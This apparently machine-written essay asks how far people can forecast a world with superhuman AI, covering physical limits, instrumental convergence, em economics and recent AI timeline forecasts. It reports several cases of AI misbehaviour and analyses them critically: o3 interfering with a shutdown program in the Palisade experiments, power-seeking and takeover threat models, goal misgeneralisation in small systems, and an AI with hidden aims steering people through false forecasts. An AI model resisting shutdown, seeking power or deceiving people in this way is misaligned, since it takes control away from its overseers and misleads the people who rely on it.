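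Nielsen's second example was copying an unknown quantum state, which two groups of researchers proved impossible in 1982. Suppose a machine can copy a particle in state A, producing two particles in A, and can do the same for state B. In quantum mechanics, a particle can also be in an equal combination of A and B, and the machine must act on each part of the combination as it would on that part alone. The output is then a combination of "both in A" and "both in B", so a measurement always finds the two particles in the same state. Two true copies would be independent, and measurements would find them in different states half the time. The proof used only facts physicists had known since the 1920s, so people may be able to find further limits without discovering new physics.

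His third example came from computer science. A circuit is a network of simple logical components called gates, and working out its output takes time in proportion to the number of gates. But a short rule can describe an enormous circuit. If the rule numbers the gates with 200 binary digits, the circuit can have about 10⁶⁰ gates. A computer that evaluated 10³⁰ gates a second would need nearly four trillion times the age of the universe to finish. Some of these circuits can be evaluated faster, but mathematicians have proved that no method is fast for all of them. Nielsen wrote that this was also true of quantum computers. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it.

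Vinge once supposed that after the singularity people could achieve any goal they could state and objectively measure. In his reply, he accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain, but added that extreme successes were still possible.

These limits rule out a conversation with another star within a year, but they are compatible with both human extinction and a golden age, which is their main weakness as forecasts. The proven limits on computation also tend to concern artificial problems. Nobody has proved, for example, that the encryption protecting most bank transfers is hard to break.

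A few limits do matter to people now. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a coded message is unreadable if the sender combines it with a random key that is as long as the message, kept secret and never reused. Someone who intercepts the three letters QXB learns nothing about which letters they stand for, because one key turns them into YES, another into WAR, and every other set of three letters has its own key. Greater intelligence doesn't help, since the coded letters contain no clue. So a person who encrypts a message this way today and destroys every copy of the key can predict that no superhuman mind will ever read it from the coded text, though one might still guess what it said from other evidence.

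Physicists may also be wrong about the limits. In 1862 Lord Kelvin calculated from the energy sources then known that the sun had almost certainly lit the earth for less than 500 million years. The true figure is about 4.6 billion. Kelvin had allowed for the possibility of an unknown source, and the sun in fact runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody had yet discovered. The limit on signalling isn't certain either, but it is more secure than his estimate because it doesn't depend on a complete list of energy sources and a century of experiments has supported it.

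### What the minds will want

Nick Bostrom thought that people could perhaps predict a great deal more. He reasoned in the symposium that people would create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so could influence their values. The superintelligences would have technology powerful enough to make the world fit those values. A forecaster would therefore need to work out which values the most influential people were likely to hold when the first superintelligence appeared.

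Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, each value has a state of the world that satisfies it best, and once history is on track to one of these states, it continues until it gets there. If the dominant value were pleasure, for example, the minds would gradually rearrange all the matter they could reach to produce as much pleasure as possible. A forecaster could predict the result without predicting the steps, just as one can predict that a strong chess engine will win without predicting its moves. The hypothesis also replaces a question about superhuman minds with one about human beings, whom forecasters know much better.

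The state that a value favours might be hard to compute, as Bostrom admitted, and small differences between values could change that state enormously. Two people might both want everyone to be happy, but one might mean families on planets like the earth, and the other as many blissful experiences as possible, with or without bodies. They might agree about every political question today and still want completely different universes.

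A superhuman mind might also not have the values its makers intended. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes several small systems that learned the wrong goal. Researchers trained one to open chests with keys, but in a place with plenty of keys it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where there were many, then harvested every tree in new places. Anyone who predicted these systems' behaviour from what their designers wanted would have been wrong.

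Thorstad thinks such mistakes will become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied conditions. He points out that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. But a system can identify its designers' goals without sharing them, and the track hypothesis requires the mind to share its designers' values.

The values might also change. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) explained that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, but he now listed exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would trade with it. It might drop part of a complicated goal if storing it took more resources than it was worth. People also sometimes make choices that they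 expect to change their values, as when someone who doesn't yet care much about children decides to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake.

### What almost any goal requires

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. According to *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the book's companion website, people can't predict what a superintelligence will ultimately want, but they can predict some of the things it will need. The site makes a comparison with drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

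The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made this argument in 2008. According to *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, he held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would, by default, have incentives to acquire things such as computing power and resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "basic AI drives". Bostrom found the word "drive" misleading, because an agent could act this way without feeling any urge to. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

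Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. It is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means. A superintelligence that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would calculate more of them if it kept running, kept its goal, became more intelligent, and got better technology and more energy. The same things would help a mind that wanted to make paperclips or count grains of sand.

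The same reasoning also works backwards. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* imagines finding a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. We could tell that advanced aliens had built it without knowing what it did, because such a machine would be useful for many possible purposes.

Being capable at one task isn't enough to cause this behaviour. Deep Blue never tried to stop anyone from unplugging it, even though it could not win a game once unplugged. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, to behave this way an agent must choose its actions for their expected consequences across many subjects, and must know basic facts about its situation, such as that it runs on hardware which people can switch off.

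### Expansion into space

At the symposium, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation that spread in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He later explained why this hardly depends on the superintelligence's goal. A mind with mature technology could build a spacecraft that made copies of itself from the material it found. Thirty-seven doublings would turn one craft into about 137 billion, roughly one for every star in our galaxy by low estimates. At a tenth of the speed of light, the craft could cross the galaxy in about a million years.

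The mind would spend its own resources only on the first craft, so even a small benefit could justify building it. A mind that cared only about its home planet could use the resources of other stars to defend that planet or to calculate how to run it better. Even one that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had made them correctly, if it had no better use for those resources.

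This argument assumes a single mind without serious rivals, and technology that makes expansion easy. Bostrom acknowledged that other powerful minds might already have claimed the resources, and that uncertainty about rivals complicates the reasoning in ways that people don't yet fully understand. He also wrote that the prediction covers only the mind's broad aims, not its "specific actions".

Existing astronomical observations have some bearing on this forecast, unlike most forecasts about superhuman minds. Vinge had suggested that the universe looks dead because advanced civilisations are too strange for us to interact with. Bostrom disagreed, since a civilisation that converted whole galaxies to its own purposes should be easy to detect. Astronomers have found no sign of one. This may be because nobody close enough has built a superintelligence, or because superintelligences don't expand,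 and the observations can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How far convergence predicts behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) tries to find out how much of this can be proved. Tarsney imagines an agent that always chooses what it expects to satisfy its goals best, and an onlooker who knows nothing about those goals and so treats every way of assigning the agent's preferences to the possible outcomes as equally likely.

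An example shows why such an agent would tend to keep its options open. Suppose it can either take outcome A now or wait and choose between B and C. The onlooker thinks each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the chance that it will wait is two-thirds. If waiting left 99 outcomes open instead of two, the chance would be 99%. Staying switched on and acquiring resources usually leave more outcomes open.

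Tarsney concludes that the claim that agents will seek power by default has some truth in it but may not predict much. For example, an agent might have to choose between controlling a shipping fleet and a laboratory. Each would let it do things the other wouldn't, and nobody can say which gives it more power without knowing what it wants. The prediction is stronger for an agent that could gain almost absolute power, because that would let it bring about whichever outcome it most prefers.

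The assumption about preferences also has the same weakness as Clemmensen's equal weights, because the result depends on how outcomes are counted. If the onlooker counted ten versions of A as separate outcomes, settling for A would look much more attractive. Engineers also train AI systems for particular purposes rather than choosing their goals at random, and they might train a system not to want power.

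Thorstad's criticism is more fundamental. He separates three claims that people often combine:

- Some things would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents would actually pursue those things.
- They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

He accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So the fact that something would be useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue it, let alone by any means necessary. Thorstad argues that the third claim requires agents whose values are very badly wrong. An AI system that cared slightly too much about green tea would have the wrong values, but it wouldn't take over the world to get more tea.

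Thorstad mainly targets the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe, which requires the third claim. Predicting some things about superhuman minds requires only the second. Economists, for example, can predict a good deal about people because most pursue money to some extent, even though few rob banks to get it. But Thorstad's objection also affects these more modest predictions about superhuman minds, because an agent with many values may give up a useful means for the sake of any one of them.

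As evidence that AI systems can have such scruples, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research, an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. GPT-4o refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about what such a system would do, since GPT-5.2's explanation of its choice about the car with failed brakes poorly predicted its next choice.

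Experiments in which models can act are more informative, but their results are ambiguous. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave AI models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. The interference stopped when Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made it clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems.

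The first result looks like instrumental convergence, since a shutdown would have prevented o3 from finishing its task. But o3 may have misunderstood which instruction mattered more, or learned in training to get past obstacles. Either way, one clear sentence removed the behaviour. If superhuman minds respond to instructions in the same way, a forecaster will need to know what people have told them as well as what would be useful to them.

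### Competition and selection

When many agents compete, a forecaster may not need to know what each one wants. Shopkeepers who persistently lose money go out of business, so those who remain will mostly run profitable shops, whether they care about profit or a quiet life. In the symposium, Bostrom expected similar reasoning to apply to superhuman minds if several independent ones competed, although he suspected that there might be only one.

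Robin Hanson has used this method in more detail than anyone else. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer before anyone builds human-level AI in another way. He calls such a copy an "em", short for emulation, and applies standard economics to a world full of them.

The clearest prediction is that wages would fall close to the cost of running an em. Suppose an em can do work worth £100 a day and costs £5 a day to run. Anyone who makes another copy gains up to £95 a day, so people keep making copies until competition among ems brings the wage close to £5. Few humans could live on that, so most would have to rely on savings, investments or charity. Hanson also expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people, and the economy to double in size about once a month.

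Selection can make a small advantage decisive. Suppose two equally large groups of minds copy themselves, one doubling every ten months and the other every twelve. After 20 years the first group has doubled 24 times and the second 20 times, so the first is 16 times as large and makes up 94% of the total. A forecaster who knew only which habits led to faster copying could predict which would become common. The same reasoning gives another reason to expect expansion into space, because the minds that chose to spread would come to occupy most of the places anyone had reached.

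These forecasts are far more specific than those based on physics, but they hold only if there are many competitors and familiar institutions. Wages fall to the cost of running an em only if people can copy ems freely and no government or cartel limits their number. Human investors keep their wealth only if ems respect human property. Hanson thinks ems would have reasons to uphold property laws, since they would depend on them too, but a group powerful enough to ignore the law might not need its protection.

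The economic forecasts also depend on competition, which the pursuit of resources could end. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a superintelligence would want to share the universe with as few others as possible, and several superintelligences that had agreed to divide it would want to keep newcomers out.

Economic reasoning can also lead to less dramatic forecasts. Max More, another of the thirteen commentators, argued that a superintelligence would need money and people's cooperation, and would mostly have to work at the speed of existing organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity clearly improved. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", whereas Hanson expects an economy that doubles every month. Their forecasts differ largely because ems could replace the slow human organisations that More expected to hold a superintelligence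 back.

Hanson's ems are fast copies of human minds, which Vinge would have called weak superhumanity. Their human motives make them much easier to forecast than strong superhumanity would be. Even Hanson thinks the age of ems might last only a year or two before something else replaces it.

### Predictions that Yudkowsky and Soares call easy

Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into "hard calls" and "easy calls". *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk's review of their book, quotes two of their examples. Nobody can say which numbers someone will choose in a lottery or which will win, but it is easy to predict that the ticket will lose. Similarly, an ice cube in hot water will melt, even though nobody can calculate where each molecule will go. In both cases, nearly every possible path leads to the same result.

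They consider it a hard call how a superhuman AI would defeat humanity, but an easy call that it could. Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and found much bolder claims, including that a superintelligence would not dutifully serve its makers and would reshape the earth in a way that left no survivors. The authors accept that easy calls can fail, as when the flight attendant Vesna Vulović survived a fall of about ten kilometres after her plane broke apart in 1972.

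Quirk agrees that artificial minds will eventually far surpass human ones, and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. He is less convinced that it would decide to, or that it would refuse to serve its makers. He also thinks the ice cube analogy suggests more certainty than is justified. But he doesn't think the exact probability matters much, since even a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough not to build such a mind.

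A review in Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, calls the book's main thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the book offers "a daisy chain of thought experiments" where it needs extraordinary evidence. Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, replied to them with an essay, reposted on an online forum as *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*. The complaint in the title is that no observation could show the prediction to be false.

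That complaint is too strong, because people could live alongside superhuman AI for a century, which would refute the prediction. But the decisive test would come too late to help anyone who had relied on a wrong answer.

The objection about open questions is more serious. A conclusion that needs several steps is an easy call only if every step is. If each of three necessary steps had an 80% chance, given the earlier ones, the conclusion would have only about a 51% chance. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the chance of each step much higher, but they would have to defend each estimate.

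Physicists know how to count the arrangements of molecules in an ice cube, and they have often observed ice melting. Anyone can also work out that a ticket in a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49 has about one chance in 14 million of winning the jackpot. But nobody knows how to count the goals a superhuman mind might have, or how likely training is to produce each of them. So even if most conceivable goals would be fatal to humanity, it doesn't follow that most of the minds people might actually build would have such goals.

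### How specific the forecasts are and what they assume

| Basis of the forecast | Example | How specific it is | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and mathematical limits | No reply from the nearest star within 8.4 years | Exact about what can't happen, but silent about what will | Current physics is right about the limit |
| Means that almost any goal requires | A superintelligence acquires resources and expands into space | Gives a general direction, but not methods or dates | The mind plans ahead, has open-ended goals and has no stronger reason to hold back |
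| Competition and selection | Wages fall to the cost of running an em | Can give prices, numbers and growth rates | Many competitors, cheap copying and stable institutions |
| The goals of the first minds | Matter gradually takes the form that produces the most pleasure | Could in principle describe the whole final state | Forecasters know the goal, it stays the same, one set of values prevails and someone can compute the result |

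More informative forecasts usually depend on more assumptions. The limit on signalling would apply however many minds there were, and whether they were kind or cruel. Hanson's wage forecast would fail if a single government restricted copying everywhere, and a forecast based on the track hypothesis could fail because of a small mistake in training.

Combining these kinds of reasoning is sometimes more useful than relying on either alone. Forecasters can infer from instrumental convergence that a superintelligence might expand into space, but not when it would reach any particular place. Because nothing travels faster than light, a spacecraft launched in 2100 could not reach a star 50 light years away before 2150. That limit holds even if the reasoning about goals is wrong and the craft never leaves. But expecting the craft to arrive requires both kinds of reasoning to be right, so combining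 them makes a forecast more specific but not more certain.

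## How do forecasters and planners deal with that period today?

Most published forecasts are about when superhuman AI will arrive, and forecasters estimate those dates from trends and equations. Fewer people forecast what happens afterwards, and they usually do so by telling a story, listing possibilities or giving a single probability of disaster.

### Forecasts of when it will arrive

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar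 work would arrive before 2028.

They had expected this to take longer, but shortened their estimate after METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported on the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

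The forecast for 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it won't have been wrong if governments halt AI development and the researcher it predicts doesn't appear. The forecasters would like to see some kind of slowdown. Eli Lifland said that if the forecast was right, pausing or slowing the most advanced work was incredibly urgent.

The group's dates have moved a lot in a short time. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November update followed. Revisions of several years to the date of an event that may be close reflect ordinary uncertainty, not a failure to understand superhuman minds.

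Some of the movement comes from doubt about method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that forecasting from the length of coding tasks AI can complete has a serious weakness, because nobody knows what length would amount to full automation. They now prefer to estimate how many times faster AI makes software engineers, subtract one, and extrapolate the doubling of what remains. Suppose AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months. The extra would be 2 after one year and 8 after two, making engineers three and then nine times as fast. The forecaster still has to decide what speed-up counts as full automation.

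Readers can also mistake one kind of date for another. In January 2026 newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast of doom. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays The Guardian, says that the new forecast gave 2034 for superintelligence but no date at which AI might destroy humanity. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his group objected that the press had compared its old most likely dates with its new medians. If someone gives 2027 a 30% chance, each of the next three years 15% and all later years combined 25%, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2029.

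Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, also focuses on when advanced AI will arrive. In its best-known question about general AI, forecasters estimate when a single system will pass a set of tests, which include a two-hour conversation with a suspicious judge and the assembly of a model car from instructions. The question closes when a system passes. Another question on the site also concerns timing, with forecasters estimating how many months will separate a weaker kind of general AI from superintelligence.

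In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which builds on Philip Tetlock's work, superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months but hardly changed their estimates. Both were forecasting a period that may contain superhuman minds, so they did not treat it as impossible to predict. But their eightfold disagreement suggests that they had little shared evidence to work from.

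### Forecasts of what happens next

Kokotajlo wrote a well-known set of predictions, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. He had meant to continue to human-level AI and beyond but "chickened out", he said when introducing a longer attempt, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the group wrote *AI 2027* because no good scenario tried to follow events all the way through.

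On its website, AI 2027 describes predicting the effects of superhuman AI as an impossible task. It compares the task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, except that superhuman AI would be an even larger departure from past cases. It says the attempt is still worthwhile, for the same reason that armed forces rehearse wars that may never happen. It also says that the forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, because the effects of AI begin to compound in 2027.

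Their method changes at about the same point. The earlier part relies on trends in computing power and AI capabilities, while the later part depends more on war games, expert comments and arguments about what a superhuman mind would want, including the instrumental convergence argument that other writers use. The story also splits into two endings, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises. If AI has the wrong goals, it could move against people as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. If it has the right goals, power by default goes to a few dozen technology executives and American officials. Humanity starts to settle space around 2030.

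These are bold predictions, with dates, about the world after superhuman intelligence. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, called the scenario a work of fiction. It will almost certainly be wrong as a literal forecast, because so many steps would all have to happen as described. Kokotajlo says only that he hopes the story will "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare. That aim is reasonable, but it makes the scenario's accuracy hard to judge, because almost any eventful decade would resemble some part of it.

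Forecasters also lack agreed terms for what they are predicting. In November 2026, Lifland wrote that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon replied that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Zvi Mowshowitz reports this exchange in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He distinguishes the date when human decisions stop making a practical difference, which could pass unnoticed, from the date when AI is visibly in charge and the date when everyone is dead.

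### What the September 2026 paper says

The most prominent recent statement is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). More than 20 researchers wrote it, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to develop modern neural networks. They describe the size and duration of any speed-up as uncertain, then try to estimate it.

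Let A be the quality of AI software. Once AI does all the research, better software amounts to more or better researchers, who improve the software further. With the paper's central figures, and if neither computing power nor anything else holds progress back, A grows according to

dA/dt = cA^1.39

where c is a constant. Each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks. All the remaining doublings, infinitely many of them, would fit into less than two further months. So this is another model that ends by dividing by zero.

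Chan and colleagues say that such models "break down in the limit", not that the world becomes unknowable at month 19. The models break down, they say, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. They add that economists have tested these models against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than an intelligence explosion.

The estimate is very uncertain even before that point. Whether progress speeds up depends on r, which compares the growth of the research workforce with the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The estimates for three areas of AI research have central values between 1.2 and 1.9, but their 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three allow for either outcome. All three estimates come from years when companies were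 also buying far more computing power, which may have made research look more productive than it was.

Chan and colleagues use equations for the pace of AI but not for its effects on society. They list medical cures, war between rivals, the loss of checks on power and human extinction as possible effects, and give no probabilities for any of them. They do argue that AI may speed up some threats more than the defences against them, because a virus copies itself while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. This argument rests on how viruses and vaccines work, so readers can follow it without understanding a superhuman mind.

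### How the heads of AI companies use the imagery

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Yudkowsky used the event horizon to mean the limit of what people can foresee, but Altman seems to mean a point of no return, since he immediately goes on to forecast what lies past it. He expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027, and thought that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He also said that nobody knows how far beyond human intelligence AI can go. He wrote that an exponential curve is smooth, though it looks vertical to someone looking ahead and flat to someone looking back.

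By August 2026 other leaders of the industry were saying that the singularity had arrived. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines it as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. This definition is close to Good's intelligence explosion and does not involve prediction, although Axios adds that the change may come faster than people can understand. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) published a lecture titled "Explore the future, or retreat from the present" and a short story about what a good singularity might be like.

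The people closest to the technology still use Vinge's vocabulary but have mostly dropped his claim that the future after superhuman intelligence is unpredictable. They are confident that life will go on, but they also sell the products that are supposed to bring about the change, so their confidence is not independent evidence that it will.

### Could AI forecasters see further?

AI systems may be able to forecast further into this period than people can. They have become good at forecasting, at least over short periods. In the summer of 2025, a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth in a Metaculus contest against hundreds of people, on questions that closed within months. That October, the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its continuing comparison of human and AI forecasts. The best model had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101, compared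 with 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

By 2026 some people were making money this way. Readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed a trader who said his AI had already taken all the easy money on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. But one trader's account is not a test, and an AI can profit from neglected questions without being better than the best human forecasters.

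Readers in the same discussion also debated whether forecasting has a limit. One argued that chaos will stop AI just as it stops people. Another replied that forecasters can't predict the weather six months ahead, but they can predict it six days ahead, which is an improvement on 1990, and can say six months ahead whether a strong El Niño is likely. There may be a limit that no forecaster will pass, but nobody knows whether the best human forecasters are already close to it.

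Forecasts that people trust also change the outcomes they predict. One reader imagined an AI predicting whether colds will become rarer. If it says they will, building owners may decide not to install better ventilation, and colds won't become rarer. Sometimes a forecaster can allow for this. Suppose that when the AI announces a probability p, the true probability becomes 0.7 − 0.5p. An announcement of 47% would then be correct, since 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.47 is about 0.47. But suppose owners do nothing if the announced figure is at least 50%, which lowers the chance to 20%, and install ventilation otherwise, which raises it to 80%. Then any figure the AI announces will be wrong. This problem would grow as people came to trust AI forecasters more. Another reader pointed out that an AI with hidden aims could use false forecasts to steer people.

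Any forecaster available before a superhuman mind arrives will be less capable than that mind, and so will face the same Vingean uncertainty that people do, perhaps in a milder form. A very good AI forecaster might still reduce unawareness by noticing options that no person had thought of, which could help a great deal. But its record, like that of Tetlock's human forecasters, would come from a world where people made the decisions.

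### Does calling the future unknowable end inquiry?

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who was one of the thirteen commentators in 1998, complained that many conversations ended with the claim that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity. He wrote that people who said this were "ending all further inquiry," as believers do when they say that something is the will of God. He worried most about people who treated the singularity as an overwhelming destiny, because that made them feel helpless. Hanson, who thought the word "unknowable" had become a mental block, quoted Sandberg with approval.

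Neither offered more than his own experience of those conversations. Some evidence points the other way. Vinge, who made the claim of unpredictability famous, went on speculating for years, and the AI Futures Project, Hanson and Bostrom have written at length about what superhuman minds would do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* could also serve as a reply to Sandberg, since it treats the period as a set of "grand challenges" that people can work on now, of which an AI takeover is only one.

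Even so, a gap of the kind Sandberg described persisted. In December 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that people were "at long last" discussing what they would do if they had a superintelligence with the right goals, after years of dodging the question. That is late, given how soon some of them expect to have one. But a belief in unknowability may not have caused the delay, since people who think the first superintelligence will probably kill everyone have an obvious reason to work on preventing that first.

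### Reasons to steer

In 1998, Bostrom argued that if people can't know anything about the world after the singularity, they have no reason to try to bring the singularity about in a desirable way, because they can't anticipate what their present actions would lead to.

His argument succeeds against the strong claim. If a government could fund one of two designs for the first superhuman mind, and nothing anyone knew made a good outcome more likely under one than the other, paying extra for the supposedly safer design would be pointless. But the argument doesn't apply to the choice of whether to build such a mind yet. Waiting ten years gives people ten more years in a world they know something about, whatever comes afterwards.

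In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that even if people couldn't prevent the singularity, they were its initiators and had "the freedom to establish initial conditions". He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and conceded that the right nudge may not be clear. Someone who knows that a shout could start an avalanche, but has no idea which way the snow will slide, has a reason to keep quiet but no reason to shout from one spot instead of another. Choosing good initial conditions requires knowing at least roughly how they will affect what follows, so Vinge's advice makes sense under his mild claim but not under his strong one.

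### Haste

Stewart Brand co-founded the Long Now Foundation to encourage long-term thinking. In a 1999 essay published by the foundation, he observed that people already spoke of the near future in months and the distant future in years. He warned that once people treat everything beyond the next few decades as unknowable, "speed becomes glorified" and they begin to admire behaviour they would once have called reckless.

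Brand gives no evidence that the idea of a singularity caused any of this, and competition for money or military advantage would explain most of the AI industry's haste without it. The reaction to the METR report in November 2026 was almost the opposite of what he feared, because the people who talked of having only months left were asking everyone else to stop. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, thought AI might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until safety and security were much better.

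Yet short horizons do seem to make people hurry, even when they are recommending caution. Lifland and colleagues opened their November update by saying that they wanted to publish quickly because the topic was urgent, and that the modelling might contain errors. They thought it very unlikely that any error would change their main conclusions. If they are right about the dates, publishing quickly was sensible, but it also makes it easier for mistakes to spread.

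### Caution and keeping options open

People who admit they don't know what is coming have good reason to be careful and leave themselves room to change course. In *Import AI 473*, Clark describes a paper along these lines from RAND, a research institute that advises the American government. The paper argues that because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown, the United States should follow a strategy of "Freedom of Action" and spend money now to preserve its options.

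Suppose a government must decide whether to allow an irreversible step that is equally likely to gain 100 points or lose 100. If it allows the step now, its average gain is zero. If it waits a year, it loses 5 points, but if it learns in that year which result to expect, it can go ahead only in the good case, and its average gain is 0.5 × 100 − 5, or 45 points. If it can't learn anything in that year, it just loses the 5 points. Waiting is valuable here because the government doesn't know the result now but can learn more about it before choosing. If the strong claim is true, it can't learn more, so the best argument for keeping options open depends on the future being partly predictable.

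A defender of the strong claim might reply that people rightly refuse to swallow an unlabelled pill, but they refuse because they know a good deal about pills, including that some are poisonous and few would help a healthy person. Someone who knew nothing relevant would have no more reason to fear the pill than to hope for a cure from it, and could use the same ignorance to justify haste.

Caution makes much better sense under the mild claim, but it has drawbacks and doesn't always favour the same course of action. A country that builds more data centres to keep its options open may look to its rivals as if it is racing. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to slow AI research could use it to hold back every company except a favourite. Delay also postpones whatever benefits AI would bring.

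Planners can take some precautions without knowing which future is coming. Mowshowitz says a plan is not good if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. One practical precaution is moving to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. A bank can do this without predicting who or what would break the old codes, or when. *AI #197* reports that in December 2026, three American government bodies issued a statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and eight large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum encryption.

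Chan and colleagues recommend similar preparations, including emergency plans for several scenarios, war games, and ways to pause particular AI research at a data centre. These can go unused if an intelligence explosion never comes, but legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, so governments would have to begin before they knew whether they needed them. Chan and colleagues also ask companies to report how much of their research AI is doing and how fast it is progressing. A government that plans to stop when the evidence changes needs to be able to see that evidence.
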